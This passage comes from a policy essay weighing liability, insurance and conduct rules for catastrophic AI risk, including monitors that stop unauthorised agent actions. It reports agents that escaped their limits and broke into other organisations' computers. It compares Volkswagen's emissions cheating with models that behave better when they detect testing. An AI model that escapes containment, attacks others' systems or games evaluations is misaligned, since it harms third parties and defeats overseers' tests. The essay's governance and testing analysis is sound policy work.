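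Developers might also prevent only the small harms. If a company halves its chance of a lawsuit without reducing the uninsurable risk, Weil's formula doubles the award, so the expected punitive payment stays the same. The formula fails if the company prevents every harm it could pay for, because then there is no lawsuit. It also works less well if the company can't pay the full award. A developer that can pay at most $10 billion cuts its expected payment from $1 billion to $500 million by reducing its chance of a lawsuit from 10% to 5%, even if the uninsurable risk stays the same. Weil accepts that the cheapest precautions against small harms may do much less to prevent large ones, but again sees no strong reason to expect this.

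Courts would also have to estimate the chance of something that has never happened. The illustrative range for the Hugging Face attack is 1 in 2 million to 1 in 40. With a range that wide, the award for risking a trillion-dollar catastrophe could be from $500,000 to $25 billion.

Weil has three replies. Any policy for reducing AI risk depends on an estimate of the risk, even if nobody states it. A jury has better information than a regulator had before deployment, because the jury knows how the system failed. Weil also told Filan that juries need not be accurate as long as their errors are not biased in one direction.

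The first reply is sound, but the second needs care because Weil wants *N* to reflect what a reasonable developer would have believed at the time. The failure can help show what the developer should have known, but a jury that has just heard about a dangerous failure may find it hard to use it only for that purpose.

The third reply holds only for companies that can pay the full award. Suppose the correct award is $20 billion, but half of juries award $1 billion and the other half award $39 billion. The average award is correct, but a company that can pay only $10 billion would pay $5.5 billion on average, compared with $10 billion if every jury awarded $20 billion.

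Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, writing in *Lawfare*, argued that tort law should fill gaps until governments regulate frontier AI. They doubted that it could deal with very large harms and worried that strict liability would hinder innovation, that courts would change the law too slowly and that some developers would ignore the threat. Weil replied that strict liability discourages only projects whose risks exceed their benefits, and that governments can subsidise research with wider benefits directly. Legislatures could announce the rules in advance, which matters because developers respond to the liability they expect. Weil proposed compulsory insurance for developers that underestimate the danger.

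### Insurance and the state

Weil's plan would require developers to buy more insurance for models with more dangerous capabilities. A developer that could neither find an insurer nor raise enough money to insure itself could not deploy its model. The duty to insure would therefore depend on a precursor indicator and apply before anyone suffered harm. Weil was still arguing for this combination of strict liability, insurance and punitive damages in a February talk at Harvard College (2026).

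Insurance alone would cover little of the catastrophic risk. If a trillion-dollar catastrophe has a 0.2% chance of happening, an insurer whose policy is capped at $10 billion expects to pay $20 million, or 1% of the expected harm. If the policy also covered punitive damages after a near miss, and there were a 1-in-10 chance of an award of $10 billion or more, the insurer would expect to pay about $1 billion for those damages and would have a much stronger reason to inspect the developer. Some states, including California and New York, forbid insurers to cover punitive damages and would have to change their laws.

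Insurance can also make companies less careful because someone else pays for their accidents, a problem economists call moral hazard. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, examines when insurers do enough to outweigh it. Insurers can charge riskier companies more, leave companies to pay part of each loss, inspect them, refuse to cover them, or fund safety research. Trout finds that insurers can do the most good where companies couldn't pay for the harm they might cause and where their customers don't already punish unsafe products. Catastrophes that mainly hurt people other than those customers meet both conditions.

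Trout thinks frontier developers may take too little care because they are racing for customers, their founders tend to be overconfident, and each company's safety research helps competitors that didn't pay for it. But a broad requirement to buy ordinary insurance would probably not help much, because insurers might compete by charging too little and checking too little. Trout recommends a narrow requirement that covers only catastrophic risks and encourages the few leading developers to form one specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, which its customers own. Each member would then have a reason to monitor the others. Trout would not let a developer meet the requirement with an insurer that it alone owns, since the developer would still bear the risk itself.

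Trout works for a company that insures AI, although the company did not fund the research. The paper's argument depends on whether insurers can price a risk with no loss record. A mutual with five members would see their test results and near misses, but it would still lack a base rate. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, adds that strict liability can raise the cost of insurance so much that it hurts the people it is meant to protect.

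The state can insure losses too large for any private policy. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 requires American nuclear operators to buy insurance but limits their total liability, so the public bears any losses above that limit. Van der Merwe and his co-authors suggested this as a possible model for AI. Weil objects that it compensates victims without making developers bear the risk of the worst outcomes. He argues that nobody knows how to make arbitrarily capable AI safe, whereas engineers do know how to make a nuclear plant safe.

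A government could answer part of Weil's objection by charging developers for its cover. If it covered all losses above $10 billion in the trillion-dollar example, a fair premium would be 0.2% of $990 billion, or $1.98 billion. It could collect the premium without waiting for an injury. But it would have to estimate the 0.2% beforehand, and Weil thinks a tax on AI risk would be hard to apply for the same reason. Developers would lobby for a lower figure, and if the government set the premium too low, it would be subsidising the risk.

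### Borrowing the three steps of disparate impact

A regulator could also use the procedure from disparate-impact law. It would first present evidence that a specific practice raises the risk of catastrophe. The developer would then have to justify the practice. Even if the developer did so, the regulator could still win by identifying a safer alternative that the developer refused to adopt.

If a developer releases an agent without a monitor that stops unauthorised actions, the regulator could replay a real incident with and without the monitor. If the agent completed an attack in 21% of replays without it and 5% with it, about 36 replays of each version would be enough for the difference to equal two standard errors.

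In *Griggs*, the gap in the figures was the harm itself, because Duke Power had kept people out of jobs. A gap between replays is only a step towards harm, so the regulator would also have to explain how such an attack could lead to a catastrophe. It would need to set a minimum size for the gap, or almost any change to a model could trigger an inquiry. A developer might keep no records so that the regulator couldn't show a gap. The Uniform Guidelines let agencies infer adverse impact from missing data in some circumstances, and an AI law could do the same.

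The result of the second step depends on what the developer has to prove. Every developer would fail if it had to show from its record that the chance of catastrophe is below 0.2%, the threshold for the $1 billion safeguard, because that would take about 1,500 model-years without a catastrophe. If any rational business purpose were enough, as the Office of Legal Counsel proposes for employers, every developer would pass, because leaving out a safeguard always saves money.

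California takes a middle course on defective products. Under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), once an injured person shows that a product's design caused the injury, the manufacturer must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. An AI developer could likewise be required to show what users gain from leaving out the monitor, and to use test results to show how well the other barriers work without it. This puts the burden of proof on the party that has the information. But in *Barker* the burden shifts only after someone has been hurt, so a legislature would have to extend the idea to cases where there is only a risk of harm.

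The third step suits AI best because it compares two versions of the same system, so its result can hold even if nobody knows how often people attempt attacks. The court would still have to check that the safeguard leaves the system useful.

Title VII also suggests a suitable remedy. It allows compensatory and punitive damages only for intentional discrimination. Employers that lose a disparate-impact case must change the practice and may owe back pay. An AI regulator could order the developer to add the monitor and impose a fine only if the developer disobeys. Such an order is easier to justify on weak evidence than a large penalty, and it doesn't require an injured plaintiff.

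Such a proceeding could also make later lawsuits easier. If the developer refused the monitor and its agent then injured someone, the refusal would be evidence that the developer knew about the danger and ignored it. That could help prove recklessness, which most states already require for punitive damages, so a court would not need to adopt Weil's more radical change to the law.

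## When to regulate conduct instead

A legislature can make a safeguard compulsory so that enforcement doesn't depend on proving a harmful effect. If the law required every developer to run a monitor that stops unauthorised actions, a developer without one would be breaking the law even if none of its agents had ever escaped. Supporters of such conduct rules think the rules suit catastrophes better than liability does.

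### How liability can backfire

Ketan Ramakrishnan was one of the writers in *Lawfare* who wanted tort law to fill the gaps until governments acted, and wrote in 2024 that detailed regulation might be premature because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet emerged. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ramakrishnan says that these capabilities are now emerging and that rules that apply before any harm occurs are urgently needed.

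One argument for regulating conduct is that liability discourages developers from looking for danger. A company that searches its records for harm its models have done may find evidence that a plaintiff can use. Every industry has this problem, but it matters more in AI because the companies have most of the expertise and society relies on them to discover the risks. Anthropic found its models' break-ins by searching its own records, and heavy liability would have given it a reason not to search.

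Liability also gives developers too little incentive to prevent a harm that would bankrupt them, and it may even encourage recklessness after such a harm occurs. Suppose a company worth $50 billion learns that it will probably owe $200 billion in damages. Its shareholders expect to lose everything, so they risk little by rushing out a dangerous model that has a 10% chance of earning $300 billion. Ramakrishnan calls this a gamble for resurrection.

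Ramakrishnan would keep negligence law for ordinary harms, but wants the law to require developers to investigate and reduce their risks, and to give officials or independent experts the power to check that they do.

An opposing argument, published by the Institute for Law & AI, is that a regulator has to decide how much risk is acceptable before approving a product, and people disagree deeply about that for AI. Liability doesn't require them to agree, because the developer pays according to the harm that occurs. This is an advantage for harms that a developer can pay for. But liability would settle a disagreement about catastrophic risk only after a catastrophe had happened.

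### Shavell's four factors

The economist Steven Shavell's *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983; journal version 1984) offers a general way to choose between liability and regulation. It compares them on four factors: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether the injurer might escape a lawsuit, and how much each system costs to run.

**Knowledge.** Liability leaves safety decisions to the companies, so it works better when they know more than the regulator. AI developers know far more about their own models. But if Ramakrishnan's argument is right, liability could give them a reason to learn less. A government may also know things they don't, such as who is trying to build a weapon or what went wrong at a competitor.

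The case for regulation is stronger for the largest harms, because those responsible may be unable to pay the damages. Weil's Noema article *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* gives the example of an AI system that kills a million people. At $10 million per life, the damages would be $10 trillion, a thousand times the largest insurance policies Weil mentions.

The chance that a developer could escape a lawsuit also favours regulation. If someone used several chatbots and a textbook to make a biological weapon, the victims might never learn which developer's model had helped.

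Liability costs less to administer when accidents are rare, because courts have nothing to do until one happens, while inspectors need salaries every year. But there are few frontier developers to inspect. An agency that cost $100 million a year would pay for itself if it reduced the yearly chance of a trillion-dollar catastrophe by 0.01 percentage points.

Shavell turned the middle two factors into mathematics in a companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983). Let *x* be what a company spends on safety, *p*(*x*) the resulting chance of an accident, and *h* the harm. Society is best off when the company minimises

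*x* + *p*(*x*) × *h*

But a company that has assets *y*, and a chance *q* of being sued, minimises

*x* + *p*(*x*) × *q* × (the smaller of *h* and *y*)

Suppose a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. A developer that spends $1 billion on safety has a 0.1% chance of causing one, and each doubling of its spending halves the chance.

| Most the developer can pay | Chance of a lawsuit | Safety spending it chooses | Chance of catastrophe | Spending plus expected harm |
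| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $1 trillion | 100% | $1 billion | 0.1% | $2 billion |
| $100 billion | 100% | $316 million | 0.32% | $3.5 billion |
| $10 billion | 100% | $100 million | 1% | $10.1 billion |
| $10 billion | 50% | $71 million | 1.4% | $14.2 billion |

A regulator who knew all this would require $1 billion of spending, but even a badly informed regulator could improve on liability. If the developer can pay only $10 billion, any required amount between $100 million and $10 billion gives a lower total cost than liability alone, so the regulator could be wrong by a factor of almost ten in either direction. This assumes that the required spending improves safety, and whether it does is much harder to know than the amount.

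Shavell concludes that it is often best to use both regulation and liability. Regulation sets a minimum, and liability gives the riskiest companies a reason to do more. However, liability adds nothing when companies could pay for only a small part of the harm. In the example, a developer that already has to spend $500 million would not spend more to reduce its risk of losing $10 billion. Shavell's model therefore supports liability for harms that developers can pay for, and conduct rules for catastrophes.

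### Planning for black swans

Kolt's *Algorithmic Black Swans* reaches a similar conclusion by comparing AI with pandemics and financial crises. Nassim Taleb uses "black swan" to mean an extreme event that is hard to predict but easy to explain afterwards. Kolt argues that companies will not prepare for such events on their own, because they are competing with each other and most of the harm would fall on other people.

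Kolt proposes five principles for what he calls "algorithmic preparedness". Regulators should anticipate large-scale harm, use varied measures that are unlikely to fail together, choose measures that can expand quickly, keep experimenting with new ones, and give extra weight to the worst outcomes when they compare costs and benefits.

Diversifying safeguards is useful when nobody knows which ones work. If each of three measures has a 50% chance of being useless, and their failures are independent, the chance that all three are useless is 12.5%. If all three depend on the same test, that chance could be as high as 50%.

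Giving extra weight to the worst outcomes is harder to defend without a limit, because someone can always imagine a worse catastrophe and the principle could then justify almost any expense. Regulators who accept Kolt's case would also have to write rules for events that are, by definition, hard to foresee.

### Rules about results and rules about management

Conduct rules vary in how much they leave the company to decide. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, distinguish three kinds by the stage of a company's work at which the government intervenes. Technology-based rules tell the company what equipment or steps to use. Performance-based rules require a measured result and let the company choose how to achieve it. Management-based rules require the company to study its own hazards, write a plan for controlling them and follow it.

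American meat processing shows how management-based regulation works. Inspectors used to look at carcasses and smell them, which doesn't reveal bacteria. Since 1996 the Department of Agriculture has required meat and poultry plants to:

- identify the hazards at every stage of processing;
- find the points where they can control each hazard, such as a cooking step;
- set a limit for each of those points, such as a minimum temperature;
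- monitor the limits and correct any failure; and
- keep records that inspectors can read.

The plant chooses the limits and the methods. Inspectors do not have to approve its plan in advance, but can later find it inadequate.

Coglianese and Lazer conclude that this approach can work well when companies differ greatly and the government has difficulty measuring results. Both conditions seem to hold for frontier AI, because no single list of precautions suits every model and nobody can measure a catastrophe rate.

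In a later grid, Coglianese also separates rules that target one cause of a problem from rules that target the whole problem. The AI examples here are illustrative.

| | Requires an action | Requires a result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Aimed at one cause | Prescriptive: encrypt the model's weights | Performance-based: block 99% of a set of misuse attempts |
| Aimed at the whole problem | Management-based: study the risks, then write and follow a safety plan | General duty or liability: pay for any catastrophe the model causes |

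Performance-based rules come closest to effects-based accountability because they judge a result. But that result is usually a proxy for the harm, so a regulated party can achieve it without reducing the harm.

### Volkswagen's diesel engines

Volkswagen's diesel cars are the best-known example. American law limited the nitrogen oxides, a group of harmful gases, that a car could emit in a laboratory test. Volkswagen installed software that recognised the test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed and how long the engine had been running. The software turned the pollution controls fully on during the test and reduced them on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount.

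The Environmental Protection Agency announced the violation in September 2015. It affected about 480,000 cars in the United States, and Volkswagen soon admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software. The discovery began when researchers at West Virginia University drove three diesel cars on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment on board. Two of the three were Volkswagens, and both far exceeded the emissions limit, although they had passed in the laboratory.

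AI safety tests have the same weakness, since a model may behave better when it detects that it is being tested. This may be harder to discover and punish than the cheating Volkswagen's engineers deliberately programmed, because a model could learn to behave differently in tests without anyone intending it.

*The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese, 2017) argues that this approach has uses but won't solve every problem, and that regulators should look closely at how they will enforce it. The Volkswagen emissions case suggests measuring some results where the harm would happen. For AI, that means sampling records of ordinary use as well as running tests.

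### Conduct rules for frontier AI

Existing rules for frontier AI are mostly management-based. Under SB 53, the California law whose reporting rules didn't cover the Hugging Face attack, large developers must publish a safety framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The state can fine developers that don't follow their own frameworks, which makes their promises enforceable but also gives them a reason to promise less.

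Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) points out that SB 53 doesn't require independent audits, prohibit deploying dangerous models or create a dedicated regulator. The law firm ZwillGen notes that the vetoed SB 1047 would have required annual outside audits and the ability to shut a model down completely.

A safety case is more demanding than a general framework because it must be a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. In the simplest kind, the developer argues that the model cannot cause the harm in question. As models become more capable, developers have to rely more on arguing that their safeguards would stop the harm, which is harder to prove.

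Outside assessors can check these arguments. Companies promised to hire them in the September accord, but the accord is not binding. Ramakrishnan warns that many assessors used to work for the developers, may still own shares in them and depend on them for access to the models. A law could guarantee access and limit these conflicts of interest.

Pre-release review can go further by requiring a company to get permission before it trains or releases a model. Lawfare describes a possible licensing system for models that are especially likely to threaten national security. Licensing would prevent some harms that no later penalty could undo. But the regulator would have to judge a new model before anyone had much experience with it, and a mistaken refusal would deprive people of the model's benefits.

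### Is there evidence that conduct rules work?

Nobody has shown that any of these rules reduces the risk of an AI catastrophe. The base-rate problem affects conduct rules too. It would take about 36 catastrophes to show from outcomes that a rule had halved the catastrophe rate, the same number needed to show that one developer's rate is twice another's.

Older industries have not solved this problem either. The National Academies' *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* found that rules against rare catastrophes are inherently difficult to assess. Food safety rules are easier to assess because unsafe food makes so many people ill, an estimated 76 million Americans each year when Coglianese and Lazer wrote. With that many cases, a regulator can notice a change.

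A company can carry out the hazard analyses a rule requires and still miss the hazard, as BP did at its Texas City refinery. The unit that exploded there was subject to a management-based rule that OSHA adopted in 1992, partly in response to the Bhopal disaster. BP did the required analyses but didn't identify the danger of an overfilled tower. One accident can't show how many others the rule prevented.

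OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face when SB 53 was in force and the company had a published safety framework. This is evidence that published frameworks are not enough, though the attack might have been worse without one.

Critics expect such rules to become paperwork. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute argues that when developers manage their own risks, they prefer methods that suit their existing staff and routines. It cites research by Kenneth Bamberger on how those routines can filter out the risk information a regulator wants. A company may then produce many evaluations without making anyone safer, a practice other critics call "safetywashing".

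The essay also objects to safety cases that start from what a model can do and then look for ways this could hurt people. It proposes starting from the harm and working backwards through everything that contributes to it. After Hurricane Katrina, the government built a $14.5 billion flood-control system for New Orleans, but weak public services and other crumbling infrastructure had also contributed to the deaths. That history is a good reason to include water plants and hospitals in a safety plan, but a weaker reason to stop regulating developers, since they alone control some barriers, such as the security of a model's weights.

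Conduct rules can also become outdated. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) notes that many legal thresholds relied on the computing power used to train a model. Developers then learned to make models much more capable with additional training after the main run, and some of the new "reasoning" models fell below the thresholds although they were clearly at the frontier. Ball would regulate companies instead of individual models. That would bring these models under the rules, but a required practice can still become obsolete, and a company that has complied may see no reason to do more.

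### The case for neither

Some critics think that governments should impose neither conduct rules nor special liability for AI catastrophes yet. They argue that the harms are speculative, whereas rules written now are certain to slow useful products and burden small companies more than large ones, and would probably address the wrong danger. People harmed by AI could still sue under ordinary law, and governments could focus on harms that are already happening. Under the Knight essay's proposal, for example, organisations that deploy AI would have to assess the risks of particular uses, but not systemic risks. The essay applies this approach to sexual images made without consent. Narayanan and Kapoor's case for resilience is similar.

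This argument is strong against expensive rules, such as a $1 billion safeguard against a very unlikely catastrophe, but weaker against cheap ones. If a $10 million requirement to keep complete logs and admit outside testers cut the risk of a trillion-dollar catastrophe by a tenth, it would be worthwhile as long as the original risk was above 1 in 10,000.

The choice also depends on the harm. In the incidents of 2026, agents escaped their limits and broke into other organisations' computers, so that harm is no longer speculative. An AI takeover and a pandemic that someone creates with a chatbot's help still are. I think this justifies requiring strong containment and monitoring now, while limiting the rules for the more speculative dangers to testing, record-keeping and safeguards that impose little burden relative to the risk they remove.

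### Using effects to test the rules

Evidence about effects can show whether a required safeguard works, though it is often too weak to show how likely a catastrophe is. When a rule's effect on catastrophic risk is hard to see, the National Academies suggest that regulators work with industry to track near misses and other precursors.

Suppose a developer claims in its safety plan that its monitor misses at most 1% of escape attempts. An inspector could stage 300 unannounced attempts, much as nuclear plants test their emergency generators. If the monitor caught them all, the rule of three would support the claim. If it missed nine, the claim would almost certainly be false, because a monitor that met the 1% limit would have less than a 1% chance of missing nine or more. The inspector would need to vary the attempts and make them resemble ordinary work. Otherwise, the developer could prepare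 for them, as Volkswagen did for emissions tests.

Regulators can also use near misses to test a rule. If an agent escapes from a developer that skipped a required safeguard, the regulator should penalise the developer. But if the developer did everything the law required, the rule is probably inadequate and the regulator should change it. Rules could also expire after a few years unless tests showed that they improved something.

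Liability can also reinforce the rules. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that voluntary standards may already help American courts decide what counts as reasonable care. Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures consider extra damages for a developer that injures someone after failing to hire independent investigators. If the harm is catastrophic, the developer's directors could be personally liable. The same could apply to a developer that left out a precaution that a comparable company used and that would plausibly have prevented the catastrophe. The legal standard could then rise as the best companies improve, without a new statute.

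Ball would instead reward developers who choose to be certified by competing private bodies, which the government would authorise and oversee. Certified developers would be protected from tort liability when customers misuse their models. This protection could attract developers quickly, but if a certifier's standards were too low, it would remove one of the remaining reasons to exceed them. Making the protection depend on unannounced tests would reduce that danger.

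| Decision | What should govern it |
| --- | --- |
| Which precautions a developer must take before release | Conduct rules, stricter for more dangerous capabilities |
| Whether a precaution works | Effects in staged attempts, replays and samples of ordinary use |
| Whether to change a rule | Near misses and test failures at developers that complied |
| Whether to fine a developer when nobody was hurt | Breach of a conduct rule, including a duty to report |
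| Who pays for an injury within the developer's means | Liability for the harm |
| Whether to pause a release | A conduct rule that names in advance the test results or incidents that require a pause |

The hardest case is a developer that follows every rule and causes serious harm anyway. Schwartzstein and Shleifer argue that complying with safety standards should sometimes remove liability and sometimes only reduce the penalty, because fear of lawsuits can discourage innovation that benefits society. As long as nobody knows whether the standards for AI are sufficient, reducing the penalty is safer. The developer would still compensate the people it injured but would pay no punitive damages, so it would have a reason to follow the rules and to look for dangers the rules don't cover.
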